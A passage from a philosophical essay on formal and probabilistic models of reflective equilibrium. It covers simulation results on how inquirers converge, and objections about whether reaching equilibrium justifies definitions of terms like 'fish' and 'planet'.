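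To find out how often runs fall short, Beisbart and colleagues did two tests of 500 runs each. In the first, they kept their pool of seven abstract sentences and their usual weights, and chose the initial commitments at random. The fixed point was a best-scoring state in 95% of the runs, and 75% of those states were full equilibrium states. In the second, they used the initial commitments from their four worked cases and chose the weights at random. The fixed point was a best-scoring state in 88% of the runs, and 65% of those states were full equilibrium states.

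Multiplying the percentages gives the share of all runs that ended in full equilibrium, which was about 71% in the first test and 57% in the second. The rules usually found the best score available, but a sizeable minority of runs ended without the complete agreement between theory and commitments that informal descriptions suggest. Most of this shortfall arises because Z balances account against the other two measures, so the highest score sometimes goes to a state in which the theory does not quite match the commitments.

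*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, a summary by the research group DebateLab@KIT at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, concludes from these runs that full equilibrium is the likely outcome of stepwise adjustment, and treats this as an "instrumental justification" of the method. "Likely" is fair for the first test but generous for the second. The justification is instrumental because it presents the rules as a good means of reaching states that score well on Z. No number of runs can show whether such states are worth reaching, because the same formula is used both to guide the steps and to score the result.

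The tests were also small, as all 1,000 runs used one structure of seven sentences, which the researchers had designed to be easy to follow. They presented the results as a proof of concept, and the tests do show that someone can state the method consistently and run it. Freivogel and Cacean reproduced the original results with the Python program, then simulated 576,000 set-ups using 200 random structures with six to nine sentences each, not counting negations.

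### What the model leaves out

Goodman thought that people resolve conflicts by giving up whatever they are less attached to, but the model gives every commitment the same weight. When the two definitions of fish tied, the simulated inquirer chose at random, whereas a real zoologist would have asked whether they were more certain that whales are fish or that all fish have gills. Beisbart and colleagues say that weights for single commitments would be easy to add, but that they left them out to limit the number of adjustable quantities. The weights may well be easy to add to the formulas, but choosing them is harder, because a modeller with enough freedom to set them after seeing the results could make almost any definition win.

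The fixed pool is a more serious limitation for anyone interested in definitions. An inquirer in the model cannot come across a lungfish, which has lungs as well as gills, and ask whether their definition handles it correctly. In ordinary explication, new cases often expose bad definitions. The modeller could add a sentence about lungfish and start another run, but the model has no rule for when to look for new cases or which to look for.

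The inquirer also cannot invent a concept. In the example, the inquirer chose the gill definition because someone had already written it into the pool. Without s5, the inquirer would have had to make do with the other sentences, and the score would not have shown that a better definition existed. Much of the work in Carnap's examples is devising the new concept, but the model starts after the candidates have been devised.

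The model also uses the same vocabulary for commitments and principles. On Brun's account, commitments use the old concept and principles use the new one, so "whales are fish" and "a piscis has gills" do not contradict each other. In the model, "fish" must mean the same thing in all seven sentences, or the arguments connecting them would be invalid. The model therefore represents adjusting a concept but does not represent replacing one with another, as when a geometer uses pairs of lines in place of points.

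The only theoretical aims in the score are simplicity and scope, and it measures both by counting sentences. It leaves out exactness, explanatory power and any particular job that the concept is supposed to do. As a result, the theory can again be a bare list, which Brun's requirement about theoretical aims was meant to exclude. For example, we can add an eighth sentence to the pool in the first fish case, "whales, sharks and trout are fish", with the obvious arguments connecting it to s1, s2 and s3. As a theory, this sentence just lists what the inquirer already believes, but it is a single principle, so its systematicity is 1. It beats the water definition in the first theory step, by 0.988 to 0.981, because it implies fewer sentences that the inquirer has not yet accepted. The run ends with the list as the theory and a perfect score of 1.

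Beisbart and colleagues recognize this kind of problem. They note that a pool need not contain every combination of its sentences, and they suggest keeping complicated principles and artificial predicates out of it. That works, but a person has to judge which sentences are too complicated or artificial before the program starts. Some of the most important decisions about a definition then happen outside the process that was supposed to make them explicit. Freivogel and Cacean discuss shortcomings of the systematicity measure and compare several replacements, which might reduce the need for this screening.

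Most of these omissions are deliberate simplifications, and a modeller could repair several of them. Even in the model's present form, anyone who uses it to defend the gill definition has to write down things that informal arguments leave out: the initial commitments, the rival definitions, the assumed inferences and the weights. A critic can then change one of these and run the program again. That could also be useful when the definition comes from an AI system.

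### A probabilistic alternative

The philosopher Finnur Dellsén models reflective equilibrium with probabilities. In his account, an inquirer's judgments are credences, or degrees of belief between 0 and 1. Accepting a theory is a different attitude, a policy of using it as a premise in some context. Dellsén asks which theories an inquirer should accept, given their credences.

An inquirer who accepts every claim whose probability is above some threshold can end up accepting two claims separately but not together. Suppose the threshold is 0.75 and two independent claims each have a probability of 0.8. Each claim passes, but their joint probability is only 0.64, so the conjunction does not. This makes little sense for someone who wants to use the claims as premises.

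In Dellsén's account, the inquirer instead compares comprehensive theories, each of which answers every question the inquirer has about the subject. In equilibrium, the inquirer's credences obey the laws of probability, and they accept only what follows from the most probable comprehensive theory. Suppose there are three comprehensive theories of fish, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and only the first counts whales as fish. The inquirer accepts that whales are fish because this follows from the most probable theory, even though they give the claim a probability of only 0.4. This is a precise version of the familiar idea that a good theory can override a judgment about a case.

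Dellsén's model has some advantages over the one by Beisbart, Betz and Brun. It allows for different degrees of confidence in different judgments, and it guarantees that the claims an inquirer accepts are consistent with one another. It also needs no separate weight for simplicity, provided that simpler theories tend to receive higher probabilities. But it describes only the final state, not the steps for reaching it. It also doesn't measure how far the inquirer has moved from their initial judgments, so nothing in it prevents a gradual change of subject.

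It is also harder to apply to explication, because on Carnap's view an explicatum is neither true nor false. A zoologist can be 90% confident that whales have no gills, but it is unclear what it would mean to be 90% confident in the definition of piscis. The zoologist could assign a probability to a related claim, for example that the definition will support more generalizations than its rivals. The formal model of Beisbart and colleagues avoids this difficulty because it scores a theory and a set of commitments by how well they serve the stated aims, and neither has to be probably true.

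## How far the endpoint depends on the starting point

In the fish example, an inquirer who began with three classifications concluded that whales are fish. Another, who began with the same three classifications and two general beliefs about gills and suckling, concluded that they are not. The weights and the facts about animals were the same in both runs, so only the starting point made the difference. Critics of reflective equilibrium have long suspected that this is typical, and that people who follow the method carefully end up with more or less the views they started with.

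The suspicion combines three claims. One person might reach different results from the same initial commitments. People with different initial commitments might never reach the same result. And the method might be so permissive that any claim could be part of somebody's equilibrium. These problems can occur separately. If the method left everyone's initial commitments unchanged, each person would have exactly one possible result, but people who started with different commitments would still disagree. If it assigned each person one of two results by coin toss, there would be only two possible results, but nobody could predict which one a person would reach.

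Kelly and McGrath distinguish intrapersonal convergence, where one person can reach only one result, from interpersonal convergence, where different people reach the same result. They grant for the sake of argument that reflective equilibrium leads to intrapersonal convergence, but they deny that it leads to interpersonal convergence, since people start from different places.

### The charge of conservatism

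Singer objected in 1974 that Rawls's considered judgments stay fixed once admitted. Freivogel (2023), in *Virtuously Circular*, regards this as a misreading because Rawls treated them as fixed only provisionally. Singer reformulated the objection in 2005, saying that under the narrow version of the method, a moral theory is acceptable largely because it agrees with earlier judgments that people are unwilling to give up. Richard Brandt complained in 1985 that the procedure seems to be only "a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices" because it tests commitments only by their coherence with one another.

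To make the charge precise, Freivogel describes a minimal procedure called streamlining. If the initial commitments are consistent, the inquirer picks a smallest subset from which the rest follow and calls it the theory. If they are inconsistent, the inquirer first drops just enough to remove the contradiction. The inquirer then accepts whatever else follows from the theory. The theory and commitments now fit perfectly, even though hardly anything has changed.

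An example from Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett (1980) shows why it would be bad if the endpoint depended only on the starting judgments. A gambler bets on 23 at roulette because it hasn't come up all evening. The gambler makes similar judgments about coins and dice, and sums them up in a principle: an outcome becomes more likely the longer it has failed to occur. On a fair wheel with 37 pockets, the chance of a 23 is 1/37 on every spin, whatever happened before. But the principle implies all the gambler's judgments, so bringing the two into agreement corrects nothing. To find the mistake, the gambler would need probability theory, which the wide version of reflective equilibrium would include as a background theory.

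Freivogel's *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?* compares the formal model with streamlining and with an even lazier rule, under which the inquirer keeps all the initial commitments if they are consistent and otherwise gives up one at random. The comparison covered 11,250 set-ups, with 225 argument structures, 25 sets of initial commitments for each and two weightings. Under one weighting, the model did worse than streamlining at moving inquirers away from their initial commitments, and worse than the lazier rule at removing inconsistencies. Under the other, which gave a lot of weight to account and systematicity, it did better on both counts and also produced simpler theories than streamlining. Another paper by Freivogel also finds that the model does better than a conservative baseline, according to an abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work.

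In a larger series of runs in the thesis, Freivogel tried 276 weightings on ten random structures, with 100 starts each, and checked how many of the best-scoring endpoints were full equilibrium states. The average share was 74% where account weighed more than faithfulness, and 13% where it did not. When faithfulness to the initial commitments weighs at least as much as account, an inquirer tends to keep some commitments that the theory does not support, so the commitments and the theory do not fully agree.

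These results answer Brandt only in part. They show that the method can give people reasons to revise a view that is already consistent, if they care enough about systematic theory. They don't show that the revisions are improvements, since someone who changed their opinions at random would also end up far from where they began. The test of whether the model discards bad commitments detects only inconsistency, and the gambler's commitments are consistent. Because the simulation has no content, nothing in it corresponds to the facts about roulette, so it cannot show whether the method would correct the gambler.

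### Two results from one start

Daniel Bonevac argued in 2004 that the results of reflective equilibrium are unpredictable because they depend on the path an inquirer takes. At many points the method permits more than one adjustment, and it has no rule for which to make or in what order. For example, a zoologist who believes that whales are fish and that all fish have gills, and then learns that whales have no gills, can restore consistency by giving up either belief. That choice affects which principles look attractive afterwards.

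The formal model has this problem too. In the seven-sentence test case of Beisbart and colleagues, the same inquirer, with the same starting point and weights, could end up with either a or b as the only principle, depending on a random tie-break in the first step. Freivogel lists both outcomes as full equilibrium states. Their commitments contradict each other on four of the seven sentences (a, b, d and f) and agree only on e.

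Freivogel measured how often this happens with a much larger sample. A program generated 13,000 random structures, each with seven sentences and five to eight arguments. It also generated two random sets of initial commitments for each structure, making 26,000 set-ups. He used the same weights as in the fish example, which he had picked because they often led to full equilibrium in earlier tests. He counted only full equilibrium states, reasoning that critics can't blame the method if results that fall short of its own standard diverge. When options tied, the program followed every branch instead of choosing one.

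The inquirer could reach at least one full equilibrium state in 13,621 of the set-ups (52%), and exactly one in 10,440 of those (77%). In the other 3,181 (23%), two or more were reachable, and which one the inquirer reached depended on chance.

This tests only half of Bonevac's objection. The simulated inquirer surveys all the options at each step, so the order in which they consider individual judgments cannot affect the result. Ties are the only source of path dependence in the model. Real inquirers, who consider cases at different times, might be affected much more by the order.

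The result also depends on the weights. In one of Freivogel's examples, which uses the same seven sentences, the inquirer starts committed to a, c, d and g. Sentence a implies c and d but is silent about g. The inquirer can adopt a as the only principle and give up g, or adopt both a and g as principles and give up nothing. In both cases the final commitments match the theory exactly, so account is 1 and the scores differ only in what each option sacrifices:

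a alone: Z = 1 − αF/49

a and g: Z = 1 − αS/49

An inquirer who gives systematicity more weight than faithfulness will arrive at the shorter theory, and one who gives it less will arrive at the longer theory, without either making a mistake. Freivogel therefore recommends reporting an equilibrium relative to the inquirer's whole "epistemic situation", which includes the initial commitments, the weights and the arguments taken for granted. This is sensible advice for a definition, because two people who disagree about g would otherwise look for an error in each other's reasoning when they really differ about how much simplicity matters.

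### When two people start apart

In 2,444 of Freivogel's 13,000 structures, each inquirer could reach exactly one full equilibrium state. Both reached the same state in 648 of these, or 27%. Freivogel calls this respectable, given that a program chose the starting points and arguments at random, but in the other 73% the two inquirers still reached different states.

Requiring identical results is demanding, so Freivogel also used a weaker test. Two sets of commitments are compatible if someone could accept both without contradiction, given the arguments in the structure. One person may therefore have views on matters about which the other has none. For every pair of inquirers who could both reach full equilibrium, he compared each result one could reach with each result the other could reach. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. Of the pairs that started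 compatible, 83% stayed compatible, and 27% of those that started incompatible became compatible.

The remaining 17% of the compatible pairs grew apart. In these cases, the only theories that would cover both inquirers' commitments were unattractively complicated. Each inquirer instead chose a simpler theory that suited their own commitments. The two theories conflicted, and each inquirer then adjusted their commitments to fit their own theory.

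The rise from 7% to 31% probably exaggerates how far people move towards each other. A set of commitments that contradicts itself is incompatible with every other set, and many of the random starting sets did contradict themselves. Anyone in full equilibrium has removed such contradictions, so some pairs will have become compatible only because each person made their own view consistent. A fairer comparison would use only pairs in which both people were consistent from the start.

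Freivogel's third measure, similarity, counts sentences. If two inquirers contradict each other on k of N sentences, and only one of them takes a view on m others, then:

similarity = 1 − (2k + m)/2N

In the test case with the random tie, identical starting points led to two endpoints that contradict each other on four sentences. On two more sentences, only one endpoint includes a position. The similarity between the endpoints is 1 − 10/14, or about 0.29. That is an extreme case. Across the whole sample, the median similarity was slightly higher at the end than at the start, and the gain was greatest for pairs that began far apart. Inquirers who started out more alike tended to finish more alike.

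Freivogel attributes these gains to systematicity. Everyone in the simulation is looking for a theory with few principles and many consequences, and in a small structure few such theories exist. In support of this, extra simulations that gave systematicity more weight had a larger share of compatible results. The critics who described the method as a reshuffling of prejudices had mostly ignored the search for a systematic theory. But both members of a simulated pair give systematicity the same weight. Two people who disagree about what a definition is for, like the mathematician and the linguist who want different things from a theory of "if", would not have this shared reason to converge.

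### Whether anything can be an endpoint

Some critics go further and say the method can justify anything. De Maagt suggested in 2017 that there might be as many endpoints as starting points. To test this, Freivogel took 30 random structures and ran the method on each from all 2,186 possible non-empty sets of initial commitments. In the median structure, 870 of these starts led to full equilibrium, at only 22 different endpoints. In one structure that Freivogel shows in detail, 1,143 starts reached full equilibrium, also at 22 endpoints. Half of these endpoints were each reached from about 23 starts or fewer, and a few were reached from far more.

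De Maagt's suggestion is therefore false in the model, by a factor of about 40. Some of the reduction arises because, in full equilibrium, the commitments have to be exactly the content of a consistent theory, and most sets of sentences a person might start with are not. Still, 22 endpoints is a small number. If all 22 were equally likely, two inquirers would reach the same one by chance about 5% of the time, well below the 27% that Freivogel found, although some of the difference must come from the few endpoints that many starting points lead to.

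Folke Tersman discussed a subtler version of the charge in 1993. Even if there are few endpoints, every claim in one of them may be negated in another. This was the case in all 30 structures in the simulations, where every sentence appeared in some endpoint and its negation appeared in another.

When every possible starting point counts, the endpoints will almost unavoidably include every sentence and its negation between them. Someone whose only initial commitment is "whales are fish" can make it their only principle, accept what follows from it and score a perfect 1, because the model treats any one-sentence theory as fully systematic. Someone who starts with only "whales are not fish" can do the same. This result is less damaging than it sounds, because nobody who wants to define "fish" knows so little about the subject. When Freivogel looked at single starting points instead, he found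 only 8 in 30,879 from which the possible endpoints between them included every sentence and its negation. The objection is still right in one respect, because learning that a definition belongs to some equilibrium tells us almost nothing unless we also learn which commitments lead there and whether anyone actually holds them.

Freivogel adds that people who discover that others have reached a very different equilibrium should treat this as a reason to re-examine their own. The model cannot represent this because its inquirers never learn of one another. Tersman (2024), in *Seeking a reflective equilibrium in the face of disagreement*, argues that how people should respond to such a discovery is crucial to assessing the method, and that philosophers have paid the question little attention.

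### Ten people who take one case at a time

In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a different model, in which inquirers meet cases one by one, as philosophers do when somebody thinks of a new counterexample. A case is a list of five features, each present or absent, so there are 32 possible cases. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the maximum number of features by which a case can differ from the central one and still be covered. Only some cases come with an intuition that the inquirer should accept or reject them.

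If there is no intuition, or if it agrees with the principle, the inquirer sorts the case as the principle requires. If they conflict, the inquirer can change the central case, change the tolerance, suppress the intuition, or postpone the case. A postponed case loses its intuition, and the inquirer later sorts it by the principle. No change may overturn an earlier verdict, so an inquirer who can't find a change that respects all the earlier verdicts has to postpone the case. These rules guarantee that every inquirer finishes with a principle that fits all their verdicts.

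A small example shows how much can depend on the order in which cases are considered. Suppose an astronomer describes bodies by whether they orbit the sun, are nearly round, have cleared their orbit, have a substantial atmosphere and have a moon. The astronomer's central case is Earth, which has all five features, and the tolerance is two, so a body counts as a planet if it differs from Earth in at most two features. Mercury has no moon and almost no atmosphere. Pluto has moons, but its atmosphere is very thin and it has not cleared its orbit. Each differs from Earth in two features, so the principle counts both as planets. The astronomer has no intuition about Mercury but feels sure that Pluto is not a planet.

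| What the astronomer changes | Mercury comes up first | Pluto comes up first |
|---|---|---|
| The tolerance | Both are planets | Neither is a planet |
| The central case | Only Mercury is a planet | Pluto is not a planet, and Mercury may or may not be |
| Nothing (suppresses or postpones) | Both are planets | Both are planets |

An astronomer who adjusts the tolerance would like to lower it to one, which excludes Pluto. If Mercury came up first, the astronomer may not do this, because Mercury is already on the list of planets and the lower tolerance would remove it. The astronomer has to postpone the decision on Pluto, and later accepts it as a planet. If Pluto came up first, the astronomer can lower the tolerance, and the stricter principle then excludes Mercury as well.

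Changing the central case works better here. The astronomer can exclude Pluto by moving the centre from Earth to a planet like Venus, which has no moon, and Mercury then fits easily. When Mercury comes first, this is the only small change that keeps Mercury on the list. When Pluto comes first, two other changes are just as small. The new central case could be a body that doesn't orbit the sun or one that isn't round, and either would exclude Mercury. In the model, inquirers who have ranked the features change the least important one first, and the rest choose among such changes at random.

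So one astronomer, with one principle and one intuition, can reach three different combinations of verdicts, depending on the order of the cases and the method for handling conflict. Baumgaertner and Lassiter put ten inquirers through this process separately and counted how many different equilibria they reached. There are 128 possible equilibria, excluding those in which the inquirer accepts everything or nothing. If all were equally likely, two inquirers would agree by chance less than 1% of the time.

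When the ten inquirers had little in common, they usually reached close to ten different equilibria. The starting principle mattered most. Averaged over everything else, the best outcome for groups with different starting principles was worse than the worst outcome for groups that shared one. Inquirers with the same starting principle still diverged, and they diverged more when more cases came with intuitions, because each conflict between an intuition and a principle gave them another chance to choose differently. Agreeing on which features are most important helped only slightly.

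Inquirers who resolved conflicts mostly by adjusting their tolerance agreed more often than those who mostly moved the central case, since there are only a few tolerance levels to choose from. But someone who starts with a low tolerance and meets a run of cases they want to reject can lower it so far that the principle covers nothing, not even its own central case.

The groups came close to agreement only under very restrictive conditions. Their members had to share the starting principle, the habits for handling conflicts, the ranking of features, the proportion of cases they had intuitions about and the order of the cases. If they also mostly stuck to one strategy, they often reached very few equilibria and sometimes only one. Baumgaertner and Lassiter consider it very unlikely that real people would share all this. They also report that starting with the same principle, intuitions and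 order of cases does not guarantee agreement. Different starting points therefore cannot fully explain divergence, though Kelly and McGrath's argument might suggest that they do.

When 2% of the cases came with intuitions, inquirers agreed more if their intuitions followed a pattern, for example if they felt inclined to accept a case only when it had a certain feature. The pattern made no visible difference once the share rose above 10%. Most of the inquirers' principles also didn't overlap, even when Baumgaertner and Lassiter counted two principles as overlapping if they had the same tolerance and their central cases differed in at most two features.

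Although more intuitions made inquirers' concepts differ more from one another, they also had a benefit. Among inquirers who began with a high tolerance, they tended to make each person's concept tighter, reducing the chance that the person would accept two cases with no feature in common.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter chose simplifications that make it easy for each inquirer to reach an equilibrium, and infer that real people will find it even harder to agree. That inference is doubtful for agreement within a group, because forbidding people to reopen a verdict ensures that they finish but also locks in accidental effects of the order in which they judged cases. An astronomer who could return to Mercury after dealing with Pluto might well undo such an effect. Baumgaertner and Lassiter acknowledge that rules that guarantee each person an equilibrium can make it harder for people to share one.

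### Why the two studies sound so different

Freivogel concludes that the method boosts agreement, while Baumgaertner and Lassiter call shared equilibrium surprisingly difficult. Much of the contrast comes from how they measure agreement. Suppose one endpoint attracts half of all inquirers. Two people will both reach it a quarter of the time, which is close to the rate at which Freivogel's pairs met. Ten people will all reach it only about once in a thousand attempts. The same method can therefore look fairly good for pairs but hopeless for a group of ten. Freivogel also counts partial agreement, such as a rise in similarity, while Baumgaertner and Lassiter count only identical equilibria in their main results.

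The inquirers in the two models also have different reasons to revise. In the model that Freivogel uses, they prefer theories with few principles and wide scope, which leads them towards the same small set of theories. In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model, every principle has the same form, a central case with a tolerance, so no principle is simpler than another and only the cases give inquirers a reason to revise. Freivogel's inquirers may also give up any commitment at any time, as Goodman and Brun intended, whereas Baumgaertner and Lassiter's may not reverse a verdict.

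Baumgaertner and Lassiter advise against ranking the models because they represent different activities, and the models' results are compatible. People who survey all the cases at once, want a systematic theory and are willing to revise anything have some prospect of ending up near one another, much more than people who settle each case for good as they encounter it. Most attempts to define a disputed term probably lie between these two. Astronomers, for example, did not discover all the bodies beyond Neptune at once, but when they found more of them, they reversed their earlier verdict that Pluto was a planet.

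In practice people also talk to each other. Baumgaertner and Lassiter mention courts, which must follow earlier rulings, and teachers, who tell students which analysis of a thought experiment most philosophers accept. They suspect that inquirers who told each other their principles and verdicts would agree much sooner, though neither study tests this. Such agreement would need careful interpretation, since a group can settle on a definition because its best-known member proposed it first.

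### What random sentences cannot show

In Freivogel's structures the sentences have no content, and a program chooses the arguments and the initial commitments. In real disputes about definitions, people start with many commitments in common. Those who disagree about whales, for example, still agree about trout, sharks and cows, and share most of their beliefs about anatomy. Since similar starting points led to similar endpoints in the simulations, real inquirers might agree more often than the randomly generated ones did.

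Other differences point the opposite way. Tanja Rechnitzer's application of the method to a precautionary principle, the most detailed case study so far, involves well over a hundred elements. With a hundred sentences there would be 3¹⁰⁰ possible sets of commitments, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, and no computer could search them as the model requires. Freivogel expects the number of possible results to grow with the size of the subject, especially because people outside a simulation have no exact scores for judging which option is best. When Freivogel increased the number of sentences from six to nine, the share of best-scoring endpoints that were full equilibrium states tended to fall slightly, but that range is far too small to predict what happens at a hundred.

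The percentages also apply only to particular settings. About half of the 26,000 set-ups produced no full equilibrium and were left out of the comparison, and Freivogel had selected the weights for reaching one. Freivogel and Cacean found that the model's behaviour depends crucially on details such as the weights and the number of sentences, and drew no general conclusion about how well it performs. The 27% is therefore not the chance that two zoologists will agree about fish. The simulations are better evidence about what is possible. They show that the method can bring people closer together, and that careful use of it need not lead everyone to one answer.

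A more informative test would start from the recorded commitments of real people who disagree about a real term, and would vary the weights and the order of cases to find out which verdicts change. It would also have to show which disagreements matter. The water definition and the gill definition of "fish" lead to final commitments that contradict each other on five of the seven sentences in the pool, a similarity of only 0.29. Yet both count trout and sharks as fish, and a fishmonger who never handles a whale could use either. Richard Lohse has studied a political version of this situation with the formal model. According to the project website *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, he uses simulations to look for conditions under which people with fundamentally different worldviews can still agree on how to make collective decisions, each for their own moral reasons. Similarly, people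 who need a common definition often have to agree only on how the term applies to the cases they share, not on the rest of their theories.

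## Whether reaching equilibrium justifies a definition

Goodman held that once rules and accepted inferences agree, neither needs further justification. By the same reasoning, a zoologist whose definition of "fish" agrees with their judgments about which animals are fish would be justified in adopting it. Critics object that people can bring their views into perfect agreement and still have no good reason to hold them.

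### Unreasonable judgments in equilibrium

Kelly and McGrath's example of the person who believes in occasionally killing at random is part of an argument with three premises:

1. If reaching reflective equilibrium is enough for justification, everyone who reaches it has justified views.
2. Someone could start with the judgment about killing, apply the method without a mistake, and still hold the judgment in equilibrium.
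3. The judgment would not be justified, even for that person.

Together these imply that reaching equilibrium is not enough for justification. The argument leaves open whether equilibrium is necessary for justification, or whether it adds something to views that are already reasonable. Rechnitzer and Schmidt reply that the judgment would conflict with too many of the person's other beliefs to survive. This makes the example improbable, but Kelly and McGrath's argument requires only that it be possible.

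Stich and Nisbett (1980), in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, had already made a similar argument about real people. One example is a gambler who bets on 23 because it hasn't come up all evening, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy. Many gamblers would probably endorse the rule behind such bets if somebody stated it. On Goodman's account the rule would then be justified, yet it is plainly invalid, so Stich and Nisbett conclude that agreement with practice is not enough to justify a rule.

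It matters a lot whether people endorse such rules or only use them by mistake. As an example of someone who endorsed the gambler's fallacy, Stich and Nisbett cite Henry Coppée, a philosophy professor at the University of Pennsylvania, whose textbook *Elements of Logic* taught it as a truth about dice.

Other evidence comes from experiments in which psychologists showed people figures like these: 581 treated patients recovered and 83 did not, while 287 untreated patients recovered and 41 did not. Many people concluded that the treatment worked, because so many treated patients had recovered. But 87.5% of the patients in each group recovered (581 of 664 and 287 of 328), so the figures are no evidence that the treatment had any effect. These people were also willing to endorse the rule behind their inference, that if B often follows A, then A makes B more likely. Stich and Nisbett admit that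 some of their other cases rest on anecdotes and guesses about what careful studies would find.

### Can better reflection save the gambler?

A defender of Goodman can say that these people have not reflected enough. Stich and Nisbett agree that instruction often works. When they asked believers in the gambler's fallacy whether earlier throws of the dice affect later ones, the believers usually saw the problem. But Stich and Nisbett also made a few people doubt the correct view by arguing that a fair coin must produce about as many tails as heads in the long run, so extra tails must follow a long run of heads. They stopped before converting anyone, but they infer that, with suitable guidance, many people could come to accept or reject a large number of rules, whether valid or invalid.

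The two lessons are less evenly matched than this suggests. Suppose a fair coin lands heads ten times in a row and is then tossed another 1,000 times. On average, half of the new tosses will be heads, which makes 510 heads in 1,010 tosses, or about 50.5%. The share of heads approaches one half without any surplus of tails, so anyone who checks the misleading argument can find the mistake. Checking the argument about causes turns up no such mistake. Still, a gambler may never do this calculation, and one who doesn't may be in equilibrium with everything they have considered.

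A bolder defender of Goodman can accept that the rule is justified for the gambler, though not for us. Stich and Nisbett find this bizarre because, they say, Goodman set out to analyse what people mean by "justified", and almost nobody would apply the word to the gambler's rule. Beisbart and Brun observe that this objection relies on an intuition. The objection faces another difficulty if Goodman was offering an explication, as Brun's reading of him suggests. An explicatum may depart from ordinary usage in a few clear cases, as piscis does by excluding whales, so one awkward verdict about a gambler would not refute it. But the defender would have to name some gain from calling the gambler justified, comparable to the gain zoologists could cite for excluding whales.

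To repair the account, Stich and Nisbett first consider whether a rule is justified if it agrees with the reflective practice of recognized authorities, who reject the gambler's fallacy. They loosen this proposal because it implies that anyone who said "the experts reject this rule, but it is justified" would be contradicting themselves, when they may only be foolish. In the revised version, a person who calls a rule justified is claiming that it accords with the reflective practice of whichever people the speaker considers appropriate. Disputes about whom to consider appropriate resemble political disputes, and social power or historical accident may decide them.

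This is hard to accept for "planet". It would leave a speaker who trusts the International Astronomical Union and one who trusts the planetary scientists who oppose it with little to argue about. But the two groups also disagree about whether clearing an orbit marks an important physical difference, and evidence bears on that question whichever group a speaker trusts. Stich later extended the attack in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, arguing that the most serious objection to using reflective equilibrium to choose between ways of thinking counts against a whole tradition in the theory of knowledge.

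### Which premise the defenders reject

Elgin denies that the gambler is in equilibrium. According to Beisbart and Brun, she replies that people who are justified in accepting probability theory can use it to reject the fallacy. This reply doesn't yet apply to a gambler who has never heard of probability theory.

Beisbart and Brun are willing to deny that such a gambler's view must be unjustified. Justification doesn't guarantee truth, and it depends on what a person has to go on at the time, so a claim can be justified for one person even when others know that it is false. They think it unreasonable to expect "epistemic alchemy", a method that turns any input into sensible results. (Kelly and McGrath agree that some versions of this demand are too strong.) They do think it reasonable to expect the method to lead people to find and correct commitments that are unjustified given their own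 position. They think it can, because it requires commitments to support one another as well as to be consistent, and because it brings in background theories. Some bad starting points may also never lead to an equilibrium, and then the method has not justified anything, at least not strongly.

They then make equilibrium harder to reach by requiring some of the final commitments to have credibility of their own, in addition to agreement, respect for the input commitments and service to the theoretical aims. A person who has merely arranged their prejudices into a coherent system fails this last condition. On this account, the killer in Kelly and McGrath's example may hold a coherent view without being in reflective equilibrium, so the second premise is false.

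Kelly and McGrath could call this a concession, since they had argued that agreement is not enough and Beisbart and Brun now say so too. The remaining dispute is whether independent credibility can justify a commitment by itself. On a traditional foundationalist view, some independently credible commitments are justified before anyone brings them into a system. Beisbart and Brun hold that independent credibility never suffices and that these commitments become justified only in equilibrium or close to it, a view they call weak foundationalism. This view requires that agreement can raise modest credibility to the level needed for justification, which Beisbart and Brun assume but do not show.

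It is also unclear how anyone can tell which commitments are credible. Being committed to a claim shows at most that a person takes it to be credible. Beisbart and Brun answer that normal people's assessments of credibility are reasonably accurate, and that everyone except a sceptic has to assume so. This is plausible when a zoologist looks at a trout and reports gills, but much less so when people apply a disputed word like "poverty" as their political allies do. Elgin, quoted by Knight, calls what people actually accept "fraught with idiosyncrasy".

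### Why a chosen purpose changes the argument

Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) describe Kelly and McGrath's conclusion as being about views that can be true or false in the realist sense. A stipulated definition is not true or false in that sense. When critics of reflective equilibrium object that simplicity or respect for earlier judgments is no guide to truth, a zoologist can answer that the definition of piscis was meant to be useful for biology, not true. Beisbart and Brun give a similar answer for theories in general. They take the method to aim at understanding a subject, for which simplicity and scope have a value of their own. Other defenders, including Tersman, do connect the method with truth.

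A definition can agree with all of its users' judgments and still fail at its purpose. Gamblers might define a roulette number as "due" if it has not come up in the last 100 spins. This definition is exact, simple and close to what gamblers already mean, and nothing in it is false. It also has instances, since two or three numbers will typically be due at any moment on a wheel with 37 pockets. But gamblers want the concept for choosing bets, and a due number comes up with a probability of 1/37, like every other number. Anyone can discover that the definition doesn't help with this by recording a few thousand spins and comparing how often due numbers and other numbers win.

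So the objection still applies to definitions, but its target is now the factual claim that the new concept will serve its purpose. That is often an improvement, because people can test such a claim without first agreeing on the definition. A biologist who doubts that piscis supports more generalizations than the everyday concept can look for the generalizations, whereas nobody has a comparable test for the judgment about killing.

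The purpose can also be bad, or not shared. In *Re-engineering contested concepts*, Brun (2022) takes the claim that people should adopt a definition to mean that the definition belongs to a theory in reflective equilibrium, and that this theory is justified relative to the objective that guided its development. Brun applies this to Haslanger's proposal to define "woman" partly by social subordination, which she offered for use in feminist theories meant to help fight injustice. If such a theory were in equilibrium, the reasons for adopting her definition would be partly epistemic and partly instrumental, and the instrumental reasons would depend on the aim of fighting injustice. Someone with a different aim, such as describing how people ordinarily use the word, would not necessarily have the same reasons.

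Brun excludes some uses of language from the method, such as relabelling torture as "enhanced interrogation technique", because they involve no theory development. This criterion seems too weak. An official could develop a theory of interrogation around the phrase, with consistent principles and a settled list of cases, with the objective of protecting interrogators from prosecution. The problem would then be the objective, and agreement between the official's principles and judgments would not justify it.

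The objections are therefore weakest for a term like "planet", where astronomers share most of their purposes and can check the relevant facts. They still largely apply to "justice" or "poverty", because defining these words usually requires moral judgments about who is owed what, and an unreasonable judgment at the start can affect both the definition and its intended purpose.

### Rival definitions of one subject

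If equilibrium can justify a definition for one inquirer, it can justify a different one for another. Brun regards some of these differences as harmless, because they come from different objectives or background assumptions. A fisheries officer and an evolutionary biologist who define "fish" differently may have nothing to argue about once they notice that they need the word for different purposes. It is harder when two people share their commitments, objective and background assumptions and still diverge, as some of the simulated inquirers did. Each must then admit that the other's position is as well justified as their own.

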